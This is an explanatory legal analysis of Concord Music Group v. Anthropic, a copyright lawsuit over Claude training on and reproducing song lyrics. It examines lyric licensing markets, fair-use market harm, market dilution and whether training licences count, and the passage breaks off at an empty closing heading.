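# Lyric licensing and market harm in Concord v. Anthropic

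## The lyric licensing market and the two legal tests

*Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* is a copyright lawsuit before Judge Eumi K. Lee in the federal district court for Northern California. Eight companies from three music publishing groups (Universal, Concord and ABKCO) are suing Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, over the lyrics to 499 songs. They say that Anthropic copied the lyrics to train Claude, and that Claude then reproduced them in its answers to users. In its motion for summary judgment, Anthropic argues that the training was fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence, and that when Claude's answers contain lyrics, the person who prompted for them infringes (summarised in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

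The publishers claim losses in two markets. In the display market, which is about twenty years old, websites and technology platforms pay for licences to show lyrics to the public. In the newer training market, AI companies pay for licences to copy works to train a model. The publishers say they have already sold some training licences, while Anthropic denies that they can claim such a market. What a "lost licence" would consist of depends on how the display market is structured.

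### From songwriter to screen, and back

Songwriters leave most of the business to publishers, who manage the copyrights, negotiate licences, collect royalties and pay the writers, according to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). The plaintiffs say their combined catalogue contains millions of compositions. The suit covers 499 of them.

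To show lyrics, a streaming service needs a display licence as well as its licence to play the music. The trade publication Complete Music Update explains why display licences are awkward to get in *LyricFind accuses Musixmatch of using Warner Chappell exclusivity deal to freeze competitors* (2025). Several publishers often own shares of the same song, publishers generally license lyrics themselves rather than through collecting societies, and most publishers cannot supply the words in a digital format that a streaming app can use.

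Lyric aggregators emerged to fill that gap. The two largest are LyricFind, of Toronto, and Musixmatch, of Bologna. They sell rights and data services, which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's *Order re: Motions to Dismiss* (2025) describes in an antitrust case between the two companies. To sell rights, an aggregator obtains display licences from publishers and passes the permission on to its customers. The data services include lyric transcriptions, the timing that lets an app highlight each line as the singer reaches it, translations, and royalty administration. Some customers buy both from one aggregator. Others, including some of the largest, license lyrics directly from publishers and buy only the data services.

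A lyric can reach the public by more than one route. The plaintiffs say they license directly to LyricFind and Musixmatch, to lyric websites such as Genius, to Spotify and Apple Music, and to Facebook and YouTube. LyricFind and Musixmatch then sublicense to search engines such as Google and to sites such as Lyrics.com. The routes overlap for Spotify, which the publishers name as a direct licensee, while LyricFind says Musixmatch supplies Spotify's lyric data.

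Payments go in the opposite direction. Google pays an aggregator, which administers the royalties due to the publishers, and the publishers pay the songwriters. A platform with a direct licence pays the publishers without going through the aggregator.

The amount of money in lyric licensing is hard to determine because publishers and platforms set fees in private contracts, and the plaintiffs filed their motion with heavy redactions. LyricFind alleges that Musixmatch and Warner Chappell, the publishing arm of Warner Music, never announced a major deal between them. The firmest public figure is LyricFind's claim that it facilitated over $25 million in payments to songwriters and publishers in 2024, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *LyricFind sues Musixmatch over alleged antitrust violations* (2025). LyricFind also says that Musixmatch serves more than 80% of streaming services by streaming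 volume and that LyricFind serves most of the rest.

Courthouse News has put the lyrics-licensing industry at $2.31 billion, which is hard to reconcile with LyricFind's figures. If LyricFind has 10% to 20% of the market and pays out about $25 million, total payments through aggregators would be roughly $125 million to $250 million a year. This estimate is crude because streaming volume differs from fees, payouts differ from revenue, and the total excludes direct licences. But direct licences would have to be enormous to close the gap, and the $2.31 billion is better left out of any argument about damage.

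Because the contract terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much lyric sites pay publishers in total, or when a publisher loses money because a reader asked Claude for a lyric instead of visiting a site. If the site pays a flat annual fee, the publisher loses nothing until the contract comes up for renewal. If the site pays by the view or shares its advertising income, the publisher loses a little immediately.

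LyricFind's account of the trade needs some care, because LyricFind gave it while suing its main competitor, Musixmatch. The suit, filed in March 2025, concerns a March 2024 deal that made Musixmatch the only company able to sublicense Warner Chappell's lyrics or supply the data for them. LyricFind says this shut it out of songs that make up about 30% of streams and around 60% of the top 100. In September 2025 Judge Corley let much of the case go forward, but a judge at that stage takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish them. Musixmatch calls the claim "without merit", as Music Business Worldwide's *Musixmatch says LyricFind's antitrust claim 'without merit'* (2026) reports, and LyricFind filed a second amended complaint in May 2026. The market shares therefore come from only one side, which has reason to make Musixmatch look large. The outline of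 the licensing chain is more reliable, since the publishers suing Anthropic describe the same links from their side.

The antitrust fight also bears on *Concord* in a way that neither side there has much reason to stress. Until 2024 the aggregators generally licensed the same catalogue and competed on price and features. If LyricFind is right, one exclusive deal has since changed who can sell what, and at what price. Lyric fees may thus have moved for reasons that have nothing to do with Claude, and anyone who wants to blame Claude for a fall in income has to separate the two. (Warner Chappell is not a plaintiff in *Concord*. It joined Sony's publishing arm in a separate suit in August 2026, and Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) includes the allegation that Anthropic scraped lyrics from LyricFind and Musixmatch.)

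The publishers argue that Claude belongs at the end of this chain, beside Google and Genius. People use licensed services to look up a song's words, identify a song from a half-remembered line, or find a translation, and the publishers say Claude has done all of these without a licence. They claim two resulting losses, the fee that Anthropic never paid and the fees that existing licensees may stop paying if their users go elsewhere. Only the second requires proof that anyone left Genius for Claude.

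### What the fourth factor asks

A US court decides fair use by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect of the use on the copied work's potential market or value. A transformative use, meaning one with a further purpose or different character from the original, counts in the defendant's favour under the first factor.

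The word "potential" extends the market-harm question to sales and licences that the owner has not yet made but might. The federal appeals court in New York held in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) that courts may properly consider lost licensing revenue. There has to be some limit, or every copier's failure to pay for the disputed copy would count as harm and no fair use defence could succeed. This problem is far more serious for training licences than for display licences, which many companies were buying before Claude existed.

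Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic has the burden of proving it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Lee, said so in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). The Supreme Court had warned in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) that a defendant would struggle to show fair use without favourable evidence about the relevant markets. In principle, a gap in the evidence should therefore hurt Anthropic more than the publishers.

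The rule that most expands the harm a court considers also comes from *Campbell*. The court looks at the damage this defendant did, and then at what would follow from "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant". One copier usually has little effect on a big market, so without this rule each of a hundred copiers could correctly argue that its own share of the damage was trivial. In a lyrics case, the judge asks whether Google or Genius would keep paying for lyrics if every chatbot gave them out as the publishers say Claude did.

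The publishers' brief makes the required level of hypothetical market harm seem more settled than it is. The standard in *Campbell* is a "substantially adverse impact" on the market. The publishers also rely on a Ninth Circuit decision, *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), where the test is only whether widespread use "would adversely affect" the market. If the evidence of harm is thin, the absence of "substantially" could matter.

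Two judges in the same district applied the fair use factors to AI training in June 2025, but their rulings do not bind Judge Lee. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's model on copyrighted works was fair use but denied the company summary judgment on some of its other conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future*. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had failed to show market harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications*. In a May 2025 policy study of generative AI training, which does not have the force of law, the US Copyright Office warned of market dilution. This is the harm said to arise when AI produces many competing works that do not copy the originals.

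### What irreparable harm requires

The other test, irreparable harm, applies when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant before the court has decided who is right. The publishers asked for one to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics, so they had to show harm that money awarded later could not repair. A court also considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, how much the order would burden each side, and the public interest, but it will refuse the injunction if the plaintiff does not show irreparable harm. Judge Lee refused the publishers' request on that ground in March 2025, without reaching the other considerations or the merits of the infringement claims, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (April 2025) notes.

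To get a preliminary injunction, the publishers must show how Anthropic's own conduct will harm them if it continues while the case runs. No rule lets them count the harm that would result if others did the same. *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025) quotes Judge Lee's standard that an injunction must be "grounded in evidence", not based on what harm the publishers "might suffer". Infringement is not enough by itself, since the Ninth Circuit has rejected the idea that every copyright plaintiff is automatically entitled to an injunction.

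The same loss can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a lyric site that pays a publisher $100,000 a year loses readers to Claude and agrees to pay only $60,000 at renewal. The $40,000 loss counts as market harm under the fourth fair use factor, and the judge also considers what would happen to the fee if every AI company behaved as Anthropic did. On the injunction motion, the harm is reparable because the publisher can prove the exact amount and a court can order Anthropic to pay it after trial.

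The publishers' best evidence therefore helps them on fair use but weakens their claim of irreparable harm. The more firmly they establish that lyric licences are an ordinary product with known buyers and a customary price, the easier it becomes to calculate damages. To show irreparable harm, they would need harm that is hard to price, such as licensees going out of business for good or damage to a songwriter's reputation. The refusal of an injunction is also little guide to who should win on fair use, because a judge could consistently find that Claude harms the lyric market and that money would fully compensate for the harm.

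### The case so far

- October 2023: The publishers sued in federal court in Tennessee. On 16 November they asked for a preliminary injunction, a date that comes, like that of the refiling below, from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies Concord Music's motion for preliminary injunction* (2025).
- June 2024: The case moved to Northern California, where the publishers refiled the injunction motion on 1 August. The two sides later agreed that Anthropic would maintain its guardrails, the measures it uses to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics. That left only training for the judge to rule on.
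- 25 March 2025: Judge Lee refused the injunction.
- 26 March 2025: She dismissed the claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement and had removed copyright information from the lyrics, but let the publishers amend them, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported.
- October 2025: The amended claims survived a second motion to dismiss, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (October 2025).
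- 23 March 2026: The publishers moved for partial summary judgment, a decision without trial on points where the material facts are not in dispute. They asked Judge Lee to find that Anthropic had infringed and that fair use did not excuse it.
- 20 April 2026: Anthropic filed its own motion for summary judgment. It says the publishers had dropped their claims over users' infringement the night before.
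- 17 August 2026: The publishers filed their reply, the subject of PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).
- 21 October 2026: At a daylong hearing Judge Lee appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, and said that AI-made "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.
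- 30 October 2026: At a further hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

No ruling on the two motions had appeared by early December 2026. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that in November a judge dismissed, with leave to amend, a separate suit filed in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs.

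## Does Claude take the place of licensed lyrics?

The publishers have strong evidence that Claude could reproduce their lyrics, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it instead of a licensed source. They complain of three kinds of output: lyrics Claude gives to people who ask for them, lyrics it includes in other text, and new lyrics that compete with songwriters' work. Lost revenue is harder to trace to Anthropic for the second kind than for the first, and hardest for the third.

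### Lyrics on request

The most direct claim by Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs is that Claude answers the same requests for lyrics as Google or Genius, but without a licence. Their main evidence is a test in which their investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to each of the 499 songs in the suit. The publishers report that they got verbatim or near-verbatim copies of all 499. Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts, sometimes when the prompt had not specifically asked for them. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor and the publishers' expert, compared the answers with the originals and found substantially verbatim overlap.

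Investigators wrote the prompts, which may not matter for infringement. The publishers cite district court decisions that treat a copy delivered to a plaintiff's own investigator as infringing. But it matters a great deal for market harm, because an investigator collecting evidence would not otherwise have looked the song up on Genius. The test shows what Claude could do, but not that any licensed site lost a visitor.

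The score of 499 out of 499 is also hard to interpret without the full set of prompts. Claude was a convenient lyric service if one plain request per song was enough, but a poor one if the investigators needed fifty attempts. Anthropic asked a judge in December 2025 to make the publishers produce their investigators' prompts and outputs, Law360 reported. The publishers called this a third attempt to get around the legal protection for material prepared for a lawsuit.

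Much less is public about what ordinary users did. Anthropic argues that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue, according to PayAuthors. In March 2025, when Judge Lee dismissed the claims over users' infringement, the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, as Loeb & Loeb note. The publishers later alleged in their amended complaint that Anthropic knew every time a user triggered the guardrails and had studied users' efforts to get lyrics anyway, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*. Judge Lee found it "plausible" that the lyrics draw customers to Claude, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.

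The judge was deciding whether the allegations were sufficient for the claims to proceed, so these are not findings of fact. But if Anthropic does keep records of triggered guardrails, they are an obvious place to look for the missing evidence. Each record would suggest that someone wanted a lyric from Claude. Comparing the number of records with the number of look-ups on licensed sites would give a rough idea of how much traffic those sites could have lost to Claude.

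In its September 2026 reply, Anthropic cites an expert analysis concluding that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). PayAuthors reports the conclusion without the data or method needed to assess it. "Interest" could mean searches or visits to lyric sites, and neither is the same as licence fees. Even if interest held steady, Claude could still have caused a loss if interest would otherwise have grown.

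Anthropic's same reply also cites expert analysis that Claude's current guardrails are "extremely effective". If they are, a study of recent traffic measures the effect of a chatbot that nearly always refuses to give out lyrics. Finding no effect would be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence about the effect of a chatbot that gives lyrics freely.

Anthropic also points out that lyrics are free online, and argues that reproducing them therefore cannot have been the purpose of training. Free access also matters to the question of market harm. Publishers can still earn fees from lyrics that are free to read, because Genius and Google pay for the right to show them, so a reader who switches to Claude may cost a publisher money. But Claude would not save readers any money, so they would need some other reason to switch, such as already having it open.

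The publishers respond to the lack of a measured loss mainly with a legal argument. According to PayAuthors' summary of their August reply, they argue that harm need only be likely if the use became widespread. In their March motion, they similarly describe a use that "threatens" revenue from existing licensees and, if widespread, would destroy their ability to license lyrics at all.

The conduct Judge Lee should imagine becoming widespread depends on Claude's guardrails, and the two sides disagree about when Anthropic added them. The publishers say Anthropic added guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it has long used them and later made them stronger. Early guardrails that let a lot of lyrics through would partly explain both accounts.

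Google would have less reason to keep paying for lyrics if every chatbot answered as Claude answered the investigators, but the market for displaying lyrics would lose very little if they all refused as reliably as Anthropic says Claude now does. The answers to the investigators seem the fairer basis for judging copying that has already happened, since a defendant does not undo an infringement by stopping. The refusals are more relevant to any order about what Anthropic may do next.

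The publishers are in a better position on this claim than the authors who sued in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, who had no evidence of substantially similar output. Judge Alsup wrote in *Bartz* that if users had received infringing copies, "this would be a different case". Judge Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey* that harm would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate the books. Anthropic also has the burden of proof. Still, evidence that one lyric site negotiated a lower fee because its readers had moved to chatbots would help the publishers more than another hundred examples of reproduced songs.

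### Lyrics mixed into other text

Publishers also license lyrics for use in other products, such as samples, remixes, sheet music, karaoke, greeting cards, merchandise and interpolations, which are new recordings that reuse part of an existing song. Their second claim is that Claude combines their lyrics with other text in many of the same ways, and that some of the results could damage a song's reputation. They rely on the Ninth Circuit's statement in *McGucken* that an infringing use would destroy a derivative market when it is "of the same type" as what licensed users make.

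Claude's output is a closer substitute for some licensed products than for others. A greeting card is mostly words, so text from Claude could replace a licensed verse. Someone who buys sheet music also needs the notes, and a producer who wants a sample needs the recording. A musician who releases a song containing borrowed lines that Claude supplied still needs a licence, and the publisher can still demand the fee. If a user asks for two songs spliced together as a joke for a friend, the publisher probably hasn't lost a sale.

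To prove this claim, the publishers would need to identify buyers who used Claude's text when they would otherwise have paid, or a type of licence for which that is likely. Their examples show that Claude could produce the text. Anthropic's points about who wrote the prompts also apply here.

Judge Lee may not accept that this output infringes. At a hearing on 21 October, she said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360. That is a little surprising given *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*, which binds her and on which the publishers rely heavily. In that case, the Ninth Circuit rejected fair use for a mash-up book that put the crew of *Star Trek* into Dr. Seuss's illustrated world, partly because of the market for licensed derivatives. She could distinguish the case because ComicMix planned to sell a finished book to the public, whereas Claude writes for one person at a time, and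 because some mash-ups comment on the original in a way that the court thought the *Star Trek* book did not. But she may not repeat her remark in a ruling.

### One use or two

The weight of both sides' evidence could depend heavily on whether Judge Lee treats training and outputs as a single use. Anthropic says the publishers wrongly merge the two, contrary to *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court told judges to analyse the specific use alleged to infringe. Anthropic (2024) already treated them separately when it opposed the preliminary injunction, arguing that training on the lyrics "does not harm any cognizable market", meaning any market that copyright law protects.

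The publishers cite *Warhol* too. They argue that Anthropic copied lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them, and that producing those outputs was therefore the purpose of the training. They say Anthropic's internal records prove this. Anthropic replies that it did not seek out lyrics. It says it gathered essentially all the public text on the internet, and that lyrics make up a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it collected.

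If Judge Lee decides that the training and Claude's output were one use, every lyric Claude gave out would count against the training when she considers whether the use was transformative and whether it harmed the market. The 499-song test would then be evidence about the training.

If the judge instead treats the training copies and the outputs as two separate uses, the training copies alone don't substitute for licensed lyrics, because people don't read a training set instead of visiting Genius. The outputs would then need their own defence, and fair use is a weak one for verbatim lyrics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has testified that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law.

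So for outputs Anthropic relies instead on its argument that the infringer is the user who writes the prompt. The publishers answer that Anthropic selected the training material, that its guardrails show it controls what Claude produces, and that some users received lyrics they hadn't requested. If Anthropic wins on both points, the court will judge its training without considering the outputs and will treat the outputs as infringement by users. Anthropic says the publishers have also given up their claims that it is liable for what users do. The reproduced lyrics, which are the publishers' best evidence, could then have very little effect on the result.

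Separating training and outputs seems right as a starting point, since copying a lyric into a dataset and showing it to a user are different acts. But the purpose of the copying is still a question of fact, and the outputs are some evidence of it. If the internal records do show staff training Claude to answer lyric requests, Anthropic will have difficulty keeping the outputs out of the analysis of training.

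Judge Lee has been struggling with the same problem. On 21 October she questioned how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. On 30 October she called the lack of clear answers about the categories of output an "overarching concern", according to Law360. The categories matter because a copied lyric, a mash-up and a new song raise different questions, and a single ruling on "outputs" would obscure the differences.

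### New lyrics and market dilution

If Judge Lee separates the uses, the publishers need a market loss that training causes even when Claude's answers copy nothing. The two candidates are lost licensing fees for training and market dilution. On dilution, the publishers say that Claude learned from their lyrics to write new ones that compete with the originals. An advertiser who needs a jingle can ask Claude instead of paying a songwriter, and a song with AI-written lyrics can take a Spotify playlist spot that would have gone to a human songwriter's work.

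This argument draws heavily on Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey*. He said generative AI lets people produce endless songs, articles and books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity, so a company that trains a model on copyrighted works is making something that will often undermine the market for those works and the incentive to create more. He thought it didn't matter whether the new works infringed. He wrote that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor".

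Meta won anyway, because the authors had offered too little evidence of dilution. Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution, say music publishers* describes the opinion as a toolkit for later plaintiffs, which the music publishers are now using. The Copyright Office also supported their argument in its 2025 study, warning that the speed and scale of AI output pose "a serious risk of diluting markets" for works of the same kind as the training data, because those works would face more competition for sales and audiences would find it harder to find an author's work.

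Judge Alsup had rejected the same idea in *Bartz*, two days before *Kadrey*. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, and said copyright law does not protect authors from that sort of competition. Judge Chhabria called the comparison inapt because teaching schoolchildren does not give a single person the means to generate countless competing works with almost no effort.

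ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from several outside groups, including copyright law professors and technology trade associations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, argues in its brief that dilution is not a harm copyright law recognises. There is a good argument for that view. Copyright protects the words of a song but leaves its style and subject free for others to use. A songwriter who studies these 499 lyrics and then writes better ones owes the publishers nothing, however much business they lose. The Supreme Court also held in *Campbell* that when a parody destroys demand for the original by ridiculing it, the loss does not count as harm under the fourth factor.

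The publishers' supporters read the factor more broadly. Pryor Cashman, a law firm that filed a brief on their side, says that the market harm inquiry is about competition, and that harm can exist even where outputs are not identical to the originals. The statute's wording is broad enough to allow this reading. Judge Chhabria is surely right that scale matters in practice, but market data cannot settle whether it matters legally.

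If dilution counts, the publishers still have to prove it, and their most concrete mechanism is the streaming royalty pool. Services such as Spotify divide a fixed pool of money according to each rightsholder's share of streams. Suppose the pool is $100 million and listeners play 1,000 million streams, of which 100 million are of the publishers' songs. The publishers receive a tenth of the pool, or $10 million. If 50 million streams of AI-generated songs are then added, the publishers' songs still have 100 million streams, but that is now 100 out of 1,050 million. Their payment falls to about $9.52 million, a loss of roughly $476,000.

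The sum is correct, but it doesn't show who caused the loss. Claude writes words, and an AI song also needs music and usually a voice, which typically come from other software. Many AI songs will have lyrics from another company's model, or no lyrics. If Claude wrote the words for one in ten of those added streams, its proportional share of the loss would be about $48,000.

Even the $48,000 may overstate the harm from training on these lyrics, because Claude also learned to write from an enormous amount of other text, including poems, novels and songs that the plaintiffs do not own. If Claude would have written nearly the same songs without the 499, then copying them caused almost none of the $48,000.

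According to public accounts, the publishers' evidence mostly concerns AI music in general. The publishers point to AI-generated songs crowding streaming platforms and charts, which is relevant if much of that music has lyrics by Claude. They also quote interviews that Anthropic conducted using Claude, in which creative professionals worried about "streaming platform saturation". The interviews show that people are worried, not that they have lost income.

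Anthropic's best reply relies on statements by Universal Music Group (UMG), one of the plaintiffs' corporate groups. In March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, UMG told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". Anthropic says UMG has also stated publicly that generative AI is not causing competitive harm to music publishing. These statements weaken the publishers' argument but don't defeat it. A loss can be real but too small to matter to a company of UMG's size, the fourth factor covers potential markets as well as present ones, and Concord and ABKCO did not make the statements. But a judge who wants evidence of a "substantially adverse impact" will notice that UMG, which has good reason to track dilution, had not found much of it.

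The publishers can broaden their claim under *Campbell*, which requires courts to consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Removing 499 songs from one model's training data would change very little, but if no AI company could train on any lyrics without permission, AI-written songs might be noticeably worse, and fewer of them might find listeners. The best evidence would come from comparing two models that differed only in whether their training data contained lyrics.

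Anthropic says it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics, which implies that Claude would write songs about as well without them. That helps Anthropic on dilution, but it also lets the publishers argue under *Warhol*, as they did in August, that if Anthropic did not need the lyrics, it had no justification for copying them.

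## Does a market for AI training licences count?

The publishers also claim to have lost the fee Anthropic would have paid for permission to train on their lyrics, a loss that does not depend on Claude's answers. To count that fee under the fourth factor, Judge Lee must accept both that AI companies buy training licences, or probably will, and that copyright entitles the publishers to charge for this use. The publishers and their supporters have plenty of evidence for the first point, and tend to argue as if it also proved the second.

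### What AI companies have bought

Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs say that copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers. They say they have licensed works to several AI companies for training, and name two, Udio and Klay Vision. Most of the public detail comes from the *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) filed with seven other music trade groups. Some of the plaintiffs or their affiliates belong to these groups. The main deals are as follows.

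| Deal | What it covers | What the AI company makes | Did it end a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalt with ElevenLabs, August 2025 | Songs from Kobalt's catalogue, for training | A music generator | No |
| Sony Music Publishing, Universal Music Publishing and Warner Chappell with Musixmatch, October 2025 | Lyrics, for AI uses that the trade groups do not specify | Lyric and music data services | No |
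| Universal and Warner with Udio, October and November 2025 | Music, for training | A music generator | Yes, in both cases |
| Universal and Warner with Stability AI, October and November 2025 | Music, for training | Music creation tools for professionals | No |
| Universal, Warner and Sony with Klay Vision, November 2025 | Music, for training | A music platform that uses only licensed training material | No |

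None of these deals covers lyrics for training a general-purpose language model. A publisher's licence to a music generator may well include the words, since a publisher normally controls a song's words and music together and a model that produces singing needs lyrics. But Udio is paying to use songs to generate other songs, while Anthropic used lyrics to build a model that also writes computer code and summarises contracts. The Musixmatch agreements are closest in subject, but Musixmatch was already in the lyrics business and doesn't sell a rival to Claude.

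Deals for other kinds of text involve models more like Anthropic's. The Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) lists 15 licensees, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The licensors are mostly news organisations, with some book and journal publishers but no music publishers. Anthropic is not among the licensees, and the association calls it a holdout.

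Anthropic replies that developers sign some of these deals to get access or remove legal risk, so the deals don't show that anyone pays for permission alone. Both points have some merit. The association's list mixes training licences with licences for retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up an article when a user asks about it. A newspaper that supplies a live feed or a paywalled archive is selling something a developer could not just scrape. But lyrics are free online, so a developer who pays for them is paying mostly for permission.

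Udio's deals show how legal risk can motivate licensing. Universal and Warner sued Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings, and each settled its case when it signed. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 70% chance of winning on fair use and would owe $100 million if it lost. Its expected loss is $30 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $30 million for a licence that it probably does not need. The licence is real, but the developer is paying partly to avoid litigation. Kobalt's deal with ElevenLabs and the Klay Vision deals are better evidence for the publishers because no lawsuit between the parties preceded them. Still, any AI company signing in 2025 knew that it might be sued.

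The market-size estimates are little help in sizing the market for lyric licences, because they cover AI training data generally and lyrics could be almost any share of it. The music groups cite about $2.5 billion from a 2024 news report and $3.59 billion for 2025 from a market research firm. The Association of American Publishers cites $2.62 billion for 2024.

### Can anyone license trillions of words?

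Anthropic's economist, Steven Peterson, argues that a working market for training licences is impractical because a general-purpose model needs trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). A developer would have to find and bargain with the owners of billions of texts, most of them worth too little to justify a negotiation. Anthropic made much the same argument to the Copyright Office in 2023, warning that a licensing requirement would "effectively lock up access to the vast majority of works".

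Evidence from *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) gives Peterson some support. Meta wanted to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The company then found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the training rights, that no organisation licensed them collectively, and that the publishers with rights had them only for particular regions.

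Peterson's argument is much weaker for lyrics than for the web as a whole. Music publishers control large catalogues, and RIAA and its allies point out that Musixmatch and LyricFind already license lyrics to millions of songs. Shared ownership makes lyrics harder to license, but Spotify and Google have managed to license them. Judge Chhabria also dismissed the idea that licensing would halt the technology. He wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies claim, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders".

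Still, Anthropic can also use the rule about widespread conduct to support its case. If music publishers can charge for training, so can every blogger, newspaper and forum poster whose words are on the web. A judge considering the effect of every AI company copying lyrics freely should perhaps also consider the effect of every copyright owner asking for a fee. The music groups answer that difficulty in licensing some works doesn't justify letting Anthropic take all of them for free, and that a developer can leave out whatever it cannot license.

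Even in a workable market, the publishers might earn very little. If a lyric averages 300 words, the 499 songs come to about 150,000 words. PayAuthors reports Anthropic's statement that it gathered hundreds of billions of words. If the total was 300 billion, and a developer spent $1 billion on licences and paid equally for every word, it would owe about $500 for all 499 songs, or about a dollar each. The publishers would surely refuse to sell at that price, and good lyrics may be worth far more per word than forum posts. But the size of the fee matters if the standard is a "substantially adverse impact", and there is no public evidence of a price for lyrics used in AI training.

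The publishers probably have enough evidence to show at least that a market for AI training licences exists. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit treated licences for a "handful" of photographs as evidence that a market was more than hypothetical. Developers of music generators are licensing songs and chatbot developers are licensing text, so it would be odd if no chatbot developer ever licensed lyrics.

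The Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 study. It wrote that a licensing market "need not be long-standing or exhaustive" to count, and that markets for training licences exist or are likely to develop in some fields, music in particular. The trade groups quote the Office as recognising that licences "are available to meet AI training needs", so that unlicensed training is disfavoured. But the Office made that conclusion conditional on licences being available, and said the fourth factor may favour fair use where the barriers to licensing prove insurmountable.

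### The circularity problem

Anthropic owed the publishers a licence fee only if its copying was not fair use. Suppose the going rate for training on the 499 songs is $1 million. If Judge Lee counted that lost fee as market harm weighing against fair use, as the publishers argue she should, she would be assuming the answer to the question she is deciding. The same reasoning would defeat the fair use defence of a critic who quotes a novel in a review, because the novelist could always ask for a fee.

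Judge Lee faced this problem in her March 2025 order on the injunction motion. According to Sookman, protecting the emerging licensing market would have required her to consider fair use and its effect on that market, which she was not prepared to do at that stage.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, said judges should count lost licence fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its researchers. Journal publishers had begun to sell photocopying licences through a clearing house, so the fees counted, although the market was fairly new. The court also thought it sensible to treat copying as less fair when the copier has a ready way to pay.

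Texaco's copying was not transformative, however, because its researchers wanted the articles for the same reason that anyone subscribes to a journal. The Second Circuit considered a transformative use in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), where an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead reproduced concert posters at reduced size. The posters' owner, which had a licensing business and had offered the book's publisher a licence, said it had lost a licence fee. The court refused to count the lost fee as market harm, because an owner cannot take control of a market for transformative uses merely by selling licences for them.

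The Ninth Circuit followed the same rule in *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020), a decision that binds Judge Lee. Tresóna, a music licensing company, had sued over a school choir's use of part of a song in a new arrangement. The court found the use transformative and declined to count the unpaid licence fee as market harm. It observed that every fair use plaintiff loses a market if the market means "the theoretical market for licensing" the disputed use.

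Both judges who applied these cases to AI training in June 2025 rejected the authors' claim to training fees. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to exploit it. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called the claim a clear loser even though Meta had sought licences with a large budget in mind. His ruling therefore weighs against the view that proof of demand is enough to support such a claim.

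Judge Chhabria rejected the claim to training fees but still expected that AI companies would generally have to pay copyright owners. These positions are consistent. In his view, a company needs a licence when training produces a model that will badly damage the market for the originals, most likely through market dilution. Because the obligation to pay follows from that damage, the unpaid fee cannot also count as the damage.

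### Does a real market break the circle?

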